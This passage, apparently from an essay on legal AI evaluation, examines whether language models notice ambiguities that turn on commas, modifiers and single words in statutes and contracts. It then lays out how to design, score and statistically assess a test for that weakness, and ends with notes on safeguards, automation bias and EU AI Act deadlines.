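| *Buero* | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | 66 |
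| *Gonzales* | "function or duty" | Clear | Clear | Nearly 100 |
| *Leuthauser* | "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests" | Clear | Ambiguous | 32 |
| *M&T Farms* | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | Clear | 98 |
| *Toledo* | "charged with" | Clear | Ambiguous | 43 |
| *Paulson* | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Clear | Clear | Mostly "yes" |
| *Scheu* | "abduct" | Clear | Clear | 99 |
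| *Trumbull* | "large capacity magazine" | Ambiguous | Clear | 100 |

GPT-4 Turbo and the court disagreed in four of the eight cases. A program that always answered "clear" would have disagreed in only three. But eight cases are too few to establish an error rate. Even if they were a random sample, four disagreements would be compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. The judges themselves disagreed about ambiguity in three of the cases (*Gonzales*, *Paulson* and *Trumbull*), so it is debatable whether the court's finding should count as the correct answer.

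Scher's questions also weren't quite about ambiguity. In *Trumbull*, he asked whether a Glock loaded with 17 rounds was capable of accepting a "large capacity magazine". A model can be sure that 17 rounds is a lot without thinking that "large" has an exact meaning. In *Toledo*, he asked what "charged with" covers in an extradition treaty but left out the rest of the treaty, which the court relied on.

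The disagreements also did not always affect the result. In *M&T Farms*, the court found "farming activity" ambiguous and deferred to the federal crop insurance agency's view that the term included selling the partners' crops. GPT-4 Turbo failed to notice the ambiguity but reached the same answer.

GPT-4 Turbo's average score in *Buero* overstates how reliably the model reported ambiguity. Amazon workers wanted pay for the time they spent in security queues, and the question was whether this was "time of authorized attendance". Scher asked the model 100 times, and the average of 66 matches the court's view that the phrase is ambiguous. But the individual scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, depending on the phrasing, so a judge who asked once could easily have got a confident "yes" or "no".

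Scher expected people's answers to form a bell curve around the middle but did not survey anyone. The lawyers in Martínez's study were confident even though they often disagreed, so people may also settle quickly on one reading.

Scher suspects that GPT-4 Turbo misread a list in the law at issue in *Leuthauser*. That law lets people sue the federal government over certain wrongs by officers who are empowered to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests". Airport screeners carry out searches, and the court held that this was enough. GPT-4 Turbo leaned towards "no", as if officers needed all three powers. *OrLog* found a similar weakness with "or" in other models. But GPT-4 Turbo returned only a number, so the reason may instead be that it didn't class airport screening as a search.

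### A modifier that reached too far

*United States v. Paulson* comes closest to the disputes over commas and modifiers. Federal law makes a person in certain categories personally liable for unpaid estate tax if that person "receives, or has on the date of the decedent's death" property from the estate. Suppose a daughter receives money from her father's trust three years after he dies. If the date applies only to "has", she can be liable, because she received property. If it also applies to "receives", she isn't liable, because she received nothing on the day he died.

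The Ninth Circuit held that the date applies only to "has". It relied on the last-antecedent rule, the comma after "receives", and the need to stop heirs from avoiding the tax by waiting. One judge dissented and thought the text was ambiguous.

Scher quoted the words to GPT-4 Turbo, including the comma, and asked whether the date applied to both verbs. Across the 100 versions of the question, the answer was overwhelmingly "yes". The model applied the modifier to the whole list, contrary to the court's reading, and its scores did not indicate that another reading was possible. Scher still counts *Paulson* as a case of agreement because the court and the model both treated the text as clear, even though their readings would have led to opposite results for the daughter.

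The model couldn't describe the other reading because the prompt did not allow explanations, but it could have answered 50. Scher suspects that the model gave the comma too little weight, which is plausible but untested. He could have checked by deleting the comma and asking again. If the scores stayed the same, the comma probably had little effect on the model's answer.

Scher also mentioned in the question that there was a dispute over which verbs the date applied to. An accountant would be more likely to describe the daughter's inheritance and ask whether she owes the tax. A model that applied the date to both verbs would answer "no", perhaps with a well-written explanation, and the accountant would have no reason to suspect that the answer depended on a comma.

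### Do models recognize when readers disagree?

A model could also indicate ambiguity by predicting that people will disagree. The 2023 study that supplied the insurance disputes tested this with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The model predicted more agreement than people showed, although adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the error.

GPT-4's results in *Prompting from the bench* show a similar gap. On the line that best fits them, the share of people who think the policyholder is covered is roughly

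0.565 + 0.26 × Δ

The line predicts that about 83% of people think the policyholder is covered when GPT-4 puts all its probability on "covered" (Δ = 1), and about 30% when it puts all its probability on "not covered" (Δ = −1). Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. But a judge sees only the model's "no", and would not know that nearly a third of ordinary readers might say "yes".

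The people in that study could also answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose one of two answers, so the study can't show whether the models would have admitted ambiguity if allowed to.

Newer models may not be better at admitting ambiguity. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found that models' answers to hard questions varied less than people's, even when the typical answer was similar. Developers now train many models to reason by rewarding them for answers that a program can check. Ni, Fan and colleagues note in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that this training has improved performance on many tasks, but that it was unclear whether it helps models capture informative disagreement between people. It could plausibly make models worse at handling ambiguous statutes, because it teaches them to look for one right answer.

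Waldon and colleagues suggest that a judge could ask a model for arguments on each side, including any that the parties have overlooked, rather than ask it to choose. They demonstrate this with "physically restrained", the phrase from *Deleon*. The judge then decides which argument is better, so an unstable verdict from the model matters less because nobody relies on it.

In *Paulson*, asking a model for the best argument on each side might well have led it to mention the comma. But a model asked for two readings will probably supply two, even for a sentence that has only one. The judge still has to work out whether the second reading is a real possibility or was produced because the model was asked for it.

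## What should a test for this blindness contain?

A test needs a clause that a small edit can change from one clear meaning to another, and a question whose answer depends on that meaning. Suppose a contract gives a buyer 10% off all goods, and the next sentence reads, "The discount does not apply to machines, tools or parts ordered online." The question could be whether the buyer gets the discount on a tool he orders in person.

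If "ordered online" describes only the parts, tools never qualify for the discount and he pays full price. If it describes all three kinds of goods, the exclusion covers only online orders and he gets 10% off. Because both sides worked on the wording, neither can ask a court to interpret it against the other for having drafted it.

The tester asks the same question about four wordings.

| Name | Wording | Does the buyer get the discount? |
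|---|---|---|
| Original | "does not apply to machines, tools or parts ordered online" | Contested |
| Comma | "does not apply to machines, tools or parts, ordered online" | Contested |
| Parts only | "does not apply to machines, tools or, when ordered online, parts" | No |
| All goods | "does not apply, when ordered online, to machines, tools or parts" | Yes |

The parts-only and all-goods wordings test reading comprehension, since nobody needs a canon to understand them. A model that gives the same verdict on both has not followed the text. The all-goods wording is clumsy because "when ordered online" at first seems to describe the discount. If that bothers the lawyers who check the test, the test can use "any of the following ordered online: machines, tools or parts", which means the same thing.

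The original wording and the version with an added comma test a model's knowledge of the canons and whether it will identify a text as ambiguous. The last-antecedent rule favours "no" and the series-qualifier canon favours "yes". Some courts would count the comma as further support for "yes". A model that answers "no" to both versions may have missed the comma, or its answer may reflect Kenneth Adams's view that such a comma proves little. A tester couldn't distinguish blindness from a defensible legal opinion with only these two wordings.

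The facts in a test question need as much care as the wording. Three kinds of goods and two ways to order them make six possible orders, but the two readings disagree only about a machine or a tool ordered in person. Under both readings, online orders never get the discount and parts ordered in person always do. A question about a part therefore can't show which goods the model takes "ordered online" to describe. The other four orders are still useful for checking that the model can apply the clause at all.

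The test should let the model answer "discount", "no discount" or "the clause supports both readings". All three options must appear with every wording, since offering the third only with contested wordings would reveal which ones are contested. A model that always chooses the third option will get the clear wordings wrong.

### What the controls rule out

Suppose a model correctly answers "no" to the parts-only wording and "yes" to the all-goods wording. It could still have done so for the wrong reason, and each of these controls rules one out:

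- **Reorder the list.** "Tools, machines or, when ordered online, parts" means the same as the parts-only wording, so this is a should-not-change edit. If the verdict changes, the model is sensitive to layout, and its other changes of verdict become less convincing.
- **Swap "tools" and "parts".** "Machines, parts or, when ordered online, tools" has the same shape as the parts-only wording, but now the buyer gets the discount. This catches a model that says "no" whenever it meets a sentence of that shape.
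- **Delete the exclusion.** The buyer now gets 10% off, because the contract still gives a discount on all goods. A model that answers "no" anyway must be relying on something else, such as a guess about how shops usually treat tools. Its "no" to the parts-only wording is then no evidence that it read the clause.

When Sadhu and colleagues deleted a rule, their question could no longer be answered. Here the general discount still provides an answer, which makes the deletion much easier to interpret.

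Repeated runs of the same text can't replace the reordered list. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a request for 510 judgments about contracts, Qwen-3.5-4B changed none of them, but it changed 83 when they reordered the statements to be judged. GPT-6-Astra changed 4 and 25, respectively. A tester who only repeated the request would conclude that Qwen-3.5-4B was perfectly stable, and might then attribute to a comma changes that any reordering could have caused.

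### Contrast sets and checklists

This design adapts two ideas from language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked test builders to make small edits to their own questions, usually ones that change the right answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in one question reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it answers every version correctly. Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing tests, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original questions.

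They advise testers to draft the edits without using a model, because keeping only the edits that fool one model makes the test measure that model's quirks. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove success, because nobody can write down every text close to the original. For example, a model that answers all the discount questions correctly might still misread the next clause.

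Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, and each column is a kind of test:

- a minimum functionality test asks simple questions with known answers;
- an invariance test makes a should-not-change edit;
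- a directional test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction.

The grid shows weaknesses that an overall score can hide. Three commercial products for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Those products are long out of date, but the grid suits a legal test well, where its rows would be punctuation, modifiers and single terms.

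CheckList also uses templates, which are sentences with slots that software fills from lists of words. A template could turn the discount clause into hundreds of clauses about boats, bicycles and spare wheels. These would help show whether a result depends on the word "tools". But they would all share one grammatical structure, so a hundred of them would be much weaker evidence than a hundred different clauses.

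Later work has varied the size of the edits. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) built 4,200 sets of French questions, each with an original, a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one that includes the light edits. A legal test could likewise add a comma, then move the modifier, then spell out the rule in two sentences. If a model responds only to the last change, the tester learns roughly how large a difference must be to affect its answer.

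Tests that compare a model's answers before and after an edit still produce false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 191 ways to edit a text so that the new answer should relate to the old one in a known way, and reports more than half a million test runs using 36 of them on three models. Many apparent failures were false alarms, because language is ambiguous and an edit meant to be harmless may not be. The same can happen with legal texts, where even a close synonym can trigger the change-of-term canon, the presumption that a different word has a different meaning.

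### How to choose the gold labels

The test should start with clear rewrites, because their labels are the easiest to justify. A tester can even compute the labels for all six orders with a few lines of code. The parts-only wording excludes every order for machines or tools, but excludes orders for parts only if they are placed online. The all-goods wording excludes orders for machines, tools or parts only if they are placed online.

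Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, did this for American tax law, using statutes that people had already translated into a logic program. They changed only numbers, so that the text and the program would stay aligned, and then ran the program to get the new correct answers. This produces many reliable labels with little work. The method can't label the original discount clause, because nobody can translate it into a program without first deciding what "ordered online" describes.

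The next group should be texts without such a rewrite on which lawyers nevertheless agree. Agreement varied widely between Martínez's disputes, so testers have to measure it for each text. Different lawyers should see each version, because anyone who sees both will notice the comma. The panel also needs to be reasonably large. Suppose a quarter of all lawyers would read a clause the other way. The chance that a panel of n lawyers is unanimous is

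0.75ⁿ + 0.25ⁿ

That is 44% for three lawyers and about 6% for ten. Three lawyers who agree are therefore weak evidence that the profession does.

For contested texts, the best answer explains both readings and what each would mean for the buyer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* checked whether three assistants did the opposite by applying a remembered 2022 ruling as if it settled an open question. Testers can also add a fact that favours one reading. If the contract says that the discount exists to bring customers into the showroom, a model has good reason to prefer the reading that gives 10% off a tool bought there. Like a good lawyer, the model should report ambiguity without that statement in the contract and lean towards the discount with it.

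### Can models check the labels?

Lawyers are expensive, so testers may want a model to check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a serious problem with this, which is that the checked benchmark becomes easier for language models. They used pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to sound acceptable and the other not. Many people had already chosen between the sentences in each pair, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then did the same.

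On 348 English pairs, the models agreed with the majority of people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label most people did not support, while one person caught 47%. Only 19 of the 348 labels lacked majority support, so a checker that approved every label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and catch none of the 19.

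The models' objections were also biased. Tang and Qu tested ten small open-weight models on English and Quebec French pairs whose labels people did support. The small models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that Gemini had rejected than on pairs it had accepted. Deleting the rejected pairs raised their scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. A frozen version of the experiment in Dutch produced a similar gap of 13.4 points.

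Odd-sounding sentences differ from clauses that lawyers dispute, and the English detection rates are rough because they rest on only 19 unsupported labels. Still, if the checking model and the tested model both overlook a comma in a legal test, the checker will reject the items that would have exposed the problem. Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected items to several people instead of deleting them.

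Model checkers are more useful for finding edits that have plainly failed. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two models check edited restaurant reviews that people had already labelled. Requiring both models to approve an edit removed 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the good ones. Testers who can generate plenty of edits might accept that loss, unless the good edits removed are mostly the difficult ones.

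For should-not-change edits, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It checks in both directions and keeps the lower score:

M(x, x′) = min( P(x′ follows from x), P(x follows from x′) )

Here x is the original text and x′ the edited text. The checker has to score whether each text follows from the other. If an edit deletes "ordered online" from the discount clause, the new exclusion covers everything the old one did, so the old text follows from the new one. The change shows up only as a low score in the other direction, because the new text doesn't follow from the old one. But a checker that ignores commas will give high scores in both directions even when the edit deletes a decisive comma, so a lawyer has to make the final decision.

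### How to stop a model from reciting a famous case

*O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* may be a weaker test of punctuation than it seems. Many articles explain who won, so a model could reproduce the result from its training data without using the exemption in its prompt.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how complete such recall can be. It asked a model to predict, as of December 2017, how a federal appeals court would rule on a Social Security claim. In one setup, the model gave the claimant no chance of winning, and she lost in 2018. All five factual claims behind that prediction described the court's later decision.

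Changing the decisive feature of a famous text shows whether a model is reading the text or recalling the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

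Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. One would fear a similar effect with a famous statute. However, the question "How is that possible?" invites the reader to look for a trick, and none of the models used extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles.

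Reasoning may not remove the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that even reasoning models answered trivial versions of puzzles with the original solution about a fifth of the time. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), long reasoning did not seem to help with altered school problems, although some of those problems had no solution, which makes them hard for another reason. The models in both papers are old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

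The reversed version of the Maine law has a comma after "shipment" and favours Oakhurst. If both prompts include the state's rule on ambiguous overtime laws, a model that finds for the drivers in both the original and reversed versions, and perhaps mentions the missing comma each time, is reciting the actual case rather than reading the text in the prompt.

A new clause with the same structure is safer. Suppose a law denies overtime pay for the "washing, drying, pressing, folding, bagging for collection or delivery of" hotel linen, and a driver delivers linen but never bags it. "Delivery" can be a separate activity or part of what the bagging is for, just like "distribution" in Maine. The tester can then vary two things:

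- With a comma after "collection", delivery is clearly a separate activity and the driver loses.
- Without the comma, the driver wins if the prompt says that courts read ambiguous exemptions in favour of workers, and loses if it says that they read them in favour of employers.

A model that recognises the pattern and repeats the outcome of *O'Connor* will get the employer-friendly version wrong.

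Changing the names in a real case helps less, because the facts can still identify it. A lawsuit about overtime for dairy drivers in Maine is recognisable under any name. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, replaced case names and citations with invented ones to check that models weren't relying on memory. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) adds two more versions of each passage, one that shows only the citation and one that removes it. The citation-only version is a good idea for any famous case, because a model that can give the result from the citation alone can't be getting it from the text.

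Testers can also check whether a model has memorised a text word for word. Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed models a question from a well-known tax test among reworded versions and asked which was the original. Models tend to prefer certain positions in a list, so a score corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picks the original, and pₑ is how often it picks the same position when the original isn't there. If the figures are 60% and 10%, κ is 0.56, which suggests the model has seen the question before. For a statute, the alternatives could be copies with the commas in different places.

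In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) treat a sudden drop in performance after a tiny edit as a sign of memorisation. They tested this on models that write computer code, using only edits that a person would ignore. In a legal test, a tiny edit sometimes should change the answer, so this method can be used only with edits that should not change it.

### Realistic clauses, documents and questions

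The items should cover punctuation, modifiers and single terms in roughly equal numbers, because a test made up only of discount clauses would measure one skill. An item on single terms could use a contract that lets a buyer cancel if goods arrive "late and damaged". If the goods arrive late but intact, changing "and" to "or" would let the buyer cancel, while changing the phrase to "damaged and late" would not.

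Real statutes contain many ambiguous passages that a test could use. In *Law Smells* (2021), Coupette, Hartung and colleagues searched the United States Code for patterns that often cause ambiguity, such as "and" and "or" within fifty characters of each other. They read a random sample of 100 such passages and found 38 in which the grammar didn't show which words belonged together. A lawyer could pick passages from a similar search, change the subject matter to hide their origin, and write an unambiguous version of each reading.

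The clause should also appear inside a full-length contract, where users would meet it. Its position needs to vary, because models have tended to use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle. The rest of the contract must not give the answer away. For example, if an order form in the appendix has the heading "Discounts on tools bought in person", a model can answer without reading the clause. Tests made from court records have a similar problem, because the decision may already contain the label that the model has to predict. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) masks the names of the labels but notes that the structure of a document can still provide clues.

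The question should also require the model to find the exclusion itself. One such question is how much the buyer owes for a $200 wrench that he ordered at the counter. The answer is $200 under the parts-only wording and $180 under the all-goods wording. "Does 'ordered online' apply to tools?" would be a worse question because it points the model to the clause.

Real users also write less tidily than lawyers. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal tests overstate how well models would serve people without a lawyer, because experts have already removed the irrelevant facts and put the rest in order. They added typing errors and descriptions of scenery to 100 law exam questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The models' ranking also changed, so the best model on clean questions may not be the best for the public. The sample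 is too small for firm conclusions. In a test of decisive differences, any typing errors should appear only in the user's question, because a lost comma in the contract could change the correct answer.

### Testing the whole product

When people use a model to read a long contract, they usually do it through a product. A typical one converts the file to plain text, divides it into passages, searches for those that seem relevant and sends them to the model. Any of these steps can lose the decisive text. The conversion may drop a comma, or the search may return the sentence that grants a discount without the one that limits it. The product may also truncate long passages, as the test by Sadhu and colleagues did after 300 characters.

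Each item should run in three settings: the two discount sentences alone, the whole contract pasted into the prompt, and the contract uploaded to the product as a customer would. If the model succeeds with the sentences but fails with the pasted contract, it probably has trouble finding or using the clause in a long text. If it fails only in the product, the tester should check the text that the product sent to the model. If the exclusion is missing from that text, "$180" is a reasonable answer, and a better model will not help.

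## How should the test be scored, and what should a failure lead to?

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions about contracts, and 50 of them turn on a decisive difference such as a comma. The model is blind to these differences but otherwise perfect. It gets the other 950 questions right. It also gets about half of the 50 right by luck, because each disputed clause has two possible outcomes. Its accuracy is

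(950 + 25) / 1,000 = 97.5%

When the tester writes the opposite version of each of the 50 clauses and asks again, the model gives the same answer to both versions, so it is wrong about one of them in every pair. Its pair accuracy, the share of minimal pairs on which it answers both texts correctly, is zero, even though its answers on the original clauses would probably impress a buyer.

Medical software has the same problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well across the whole population by always answering "no melanoma".

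### Which scores to report

Pair accuracy doesn't show why a model failed, or whether it also reacts to edits that shouldn't matter. A tester should report four scores together:

- Pair accuracy is the share of should-change pairs in which the model gets both texts right.
- Correct change looks only at should-change pairs in which the model got the original right. It is the share of those in which the model also got the edited text right.
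- Stability is the share of should-not-change pairs in which the model gives the same verdict on both texts.
- Ambiguity reporting is the share of contested texts for which the model answers that both readings are possible. The share of clear texts for which it wrongly gives that answer belongs next to it.

The first two scores are linked:

pair accuracy = accuracy on the originals × correct change

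If a model gets 90% of the originals right and its correct change is 80%, its pair accuracy is 72%. Low accuracy on the originals suggests the model struggles with the contracts in general, while low correct change suggests it struggles with the edits. Switching to another wrong answer counts toward rule sensitivity but not toward correct change.

The table shows how some crude strategies would score, in percentages, on questions like the one about the tool discount. It assumes that "discount" is the right answer for half of the clear texts and "no discount" for the other half.

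| Strategy | Pair accuracy | Correct change | Stability | Ambiguity reported, contested texts | Ambiguity reported, clear texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no discount" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the two verdicts | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "both readings" | 0 | undefined | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect reader | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Two of the useless strategies match the perfect reader on stability, and one also matches it on contested texts. Averaging the scores would hide this.

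### Is it blindness or noise?

A model can fail pairs without being blind to anything. If it gets each text wrong 10% of the time at random, it gets both texts right in only

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of pairs. Compare it with a model that never makes random mistakes but is blind to the edit in a fifth of the pairs. The blind model gets one text wrong in each of those pairs, so it too is right about 90% of the texts, and its pair accuracy is 80%. The two models look almost identical.

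Running the same text twice distinguishes the two models. With two possible verdicts, the first model gives the same verdict both times in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases and different verdicts in the other 18%. The blind model always gives the same verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise.

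*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reducing noise in the score by averaging several runs per question. It advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to reduce noise unless people will use the model at that temperature, because the change can alter the model's behaviour and bias the score. In an example where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions, so after a few runs a tester gains more by writing new clauses.

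The score for repeated runs should reflect how people use the tool. Suppose a model is right in nine of ten runs on one text and six of ten on its partner. A majority vote would count the pair as a success, but someone who asks once about each text would get both right answers only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

### How many pairs are enough?

If a model passes 300 pairs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. To get this figure, we look for the failure rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

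(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model fails on none of the pairs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of pairs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. Few testers could afford to have lawyers check that many.

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n the number of pairs. It wrongly gives an error of zero when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals from this formula are too narrow for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate.

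All this assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from one template are not. Miller gives the example of a real test with 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this overlap made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

A common formula for the effective number of observations is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

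Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per template, and ρ measures how far pairs from one template succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Suppose the 300 pairs come from 30 templates with ten pairs each. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much information as 55 independent pairs, and a run with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much information as 30 independent pairs, and that upper limit rises to 9.5%.

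A tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count templates instead of pairs. When there are failures, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole templates, a method that the software library *evalci* (2026) offers. Repeated runs also call for caution, because running 300 pairs ten times doesn't produce 3,000 independent pairs.

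### A worked example

An insurer wants to choose between two products, A and B. It tests both on the same 300 should-change pairs, each from a different clause.

| | B gets the pair right | B gets the pair wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the pair right | 230 | 25 |
| A gets the pair wrong | 10 | 35 |

A's pair accuracy is 85% (255 of 300) and B's is 80% (240 of 300). Their Wilson intervals overlap, at 81% to 89% for A and 75% to 84% for B. If we treat the results as two separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time between equally good products.

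That calculation ignores the fact that both products faced the same clauses. McNemar's test uses it. The test sets aside the 265 pairs on which the products did equally well or badly and looks at the 35 where only one succeeded. If the products were equally good, each of the 35 would be like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, is

2 × [C(35, 0) + C(35, 1) + … + C(35, 10)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.017

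where C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 35. At 1.7%, chance is no longer a good explanation, and A is probably better. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used this exact version of the test to compare models on 1,664 medical questions.

An insurer choosing among ten products would have 45 such comparisons to make. Even if all ten were equally good, about two comparisons on average would look significant at the 5% level, so the insurer would need a stricter standard for each comparison.

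A is better than B, but that doesn't make it good enough. A got 279 of the originals right, and for 255 of those it also got the edited version right, so its correct change is 91%. The insurer then runs every text five times. In 30 of A's 45 failed pairs, A gives the same verdict on both texts in all ten runs. Noise probably doesn't explain these 30, so A seems to miss the edit in about 10% of all pairs.

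Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and 5% of them, or 500, depend on a decisive difference. If the test clauses are typical, A misses the difference in about 50 claims. It gets half of those right by chance and the other 25 wrong. This lowers its accuracy for the year by only a quarter of a percentage point, so nobody is likely to notice the problem from the overall figures.

### How much failure is tolerable?

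How to score the test and respond to a failure depends on what happens after the model answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists. A program that supports a family doctor may not need to be as good, and one that decides which patients to see first could reasonably do worse than the existing procedure.

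Legal tools differ in similar ways. If a tool only sets the order in which lawyers read documents, a missed comma may cause a delay. If nobody reads the documents it ranks lowest, nobody will catch the mistake, and the standard should be much higher.

A lawyer who uses the tool for advice can still catch the mistake, but only by reading the clause itself, not just the model's explanation. If the tool decides claims, the policyholder has to notice the mistake and appeal. The 25 wrong decisions in the example would be hard to defend if a lawyer could have avoided them by reading the clause.

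A comparison with people can help set the standard, but the insurer has to choose whether the benchmark is the average lawyer or the best one. For clear rewrites, where no canon is needed, even an advisory tool should score close to 100%.

The insurer should set the threshold before it sees any results, and the lower end of the interval should meet it. If the insurer requires 85%, A's result isn't enough to qualify it, because A's true pair accuracy could be 81%.

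After a failure, the insurer should find out whether the model missed the edit, didn't know the rule or failed to apply it. Until the problem is fixed, the insurer can still use the model for work where a person reads every clause anyway. The retest should use new clauses, because a prompt adjusted until the failed items pass may work only on those items. The insurer should also retest when the model is updated to a new version.

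### Do the safeguards work?

If an earlier version of the text exists, the safest remedy is to run a file comparison before the model reviews the text. But file comparison can't help with a clause that was ambiguous from the start, as when an insurer receives a claim under a policy it has used unchanged for years.

The evidence for asking several differently worded questions and taking the majority answer is weak. Zhang and colleagues tried this on contracts from ContractNLI, using three requests per decision instead of one. On 30 contracts, using differently arranged requests raised the accuracy of four systems by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. On 93 other contracts, it changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero.

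Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Each system gave the same answer to all twelve requests on 72 to 84 of the 93 contracts, and 8% to 20% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, these repeated mistakes made up 42% of its wrong or unusable answers. A model that doesn't notice a comma would probably behave this way, since rewording the question doesn't make the comma easier to notice.

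Disagreement is more useful as a warning. We calculate from the same figures that Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time when its twelve answers agreed, but about 51% of the time when they differed. For the other three systems, accuracy on contracts where the answers differed was between 33% and 56%. So it makes sense to send a clause to a lawyer when the answers differ, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof.

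Another option is to require the model to state both readings of every clause and say which facts would make the readings lead to different outcomes. This should help with ambiguous clauses, but the evidence for it consists more of examples than of measured error rates. It would probably also produce false alarms. Suppose the model flags 80% of the 50 decisive questions in the opening example and 10% of the other 950. It would then raise 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct, and it would still miss ten decisive questions.

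Other changes to the instructions have not worked much better. Sadhu and colleagues found no reliable gain from making models quote the rule first. A logic solver can check a model's conclusions, but only after the model has interpreted the text.

A reviewer who checks only the flagged clauses never sees what the model failed to flag, and a small random check of the rest won't fix that. In the example, ten of the 865 questions the model didn't flag are decisive, and a reviewer who checks 50 of the 865 at random will more often than not miss all ten.

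The other weakness is automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses it as a problem for human oversight. A reviewer who has just read a fluent explanation of why the buyer pays full price may not read the clause carefully. It would be better for reviewers to read the clause and write down their own answer before they see the model's. The insurer can also slip clauses with known decisive differences into the reviewers' work and measure how many they catch.

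### Must anyone run such a test?

In the European Union, some providers will soon have to test their legal tools, though not necessarily on whether they notice decisive differences. The AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which are listed in *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They include systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, and similar systems for settling disputes out of court.

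These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If courts count as public authorities for this purpose, a court that starts using a tool in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it.

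*Article 9* in the European Commission's edition of the Act will require providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling them. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. A provider could therefore choose ordinary accuracy as its metric and report 97.5%.

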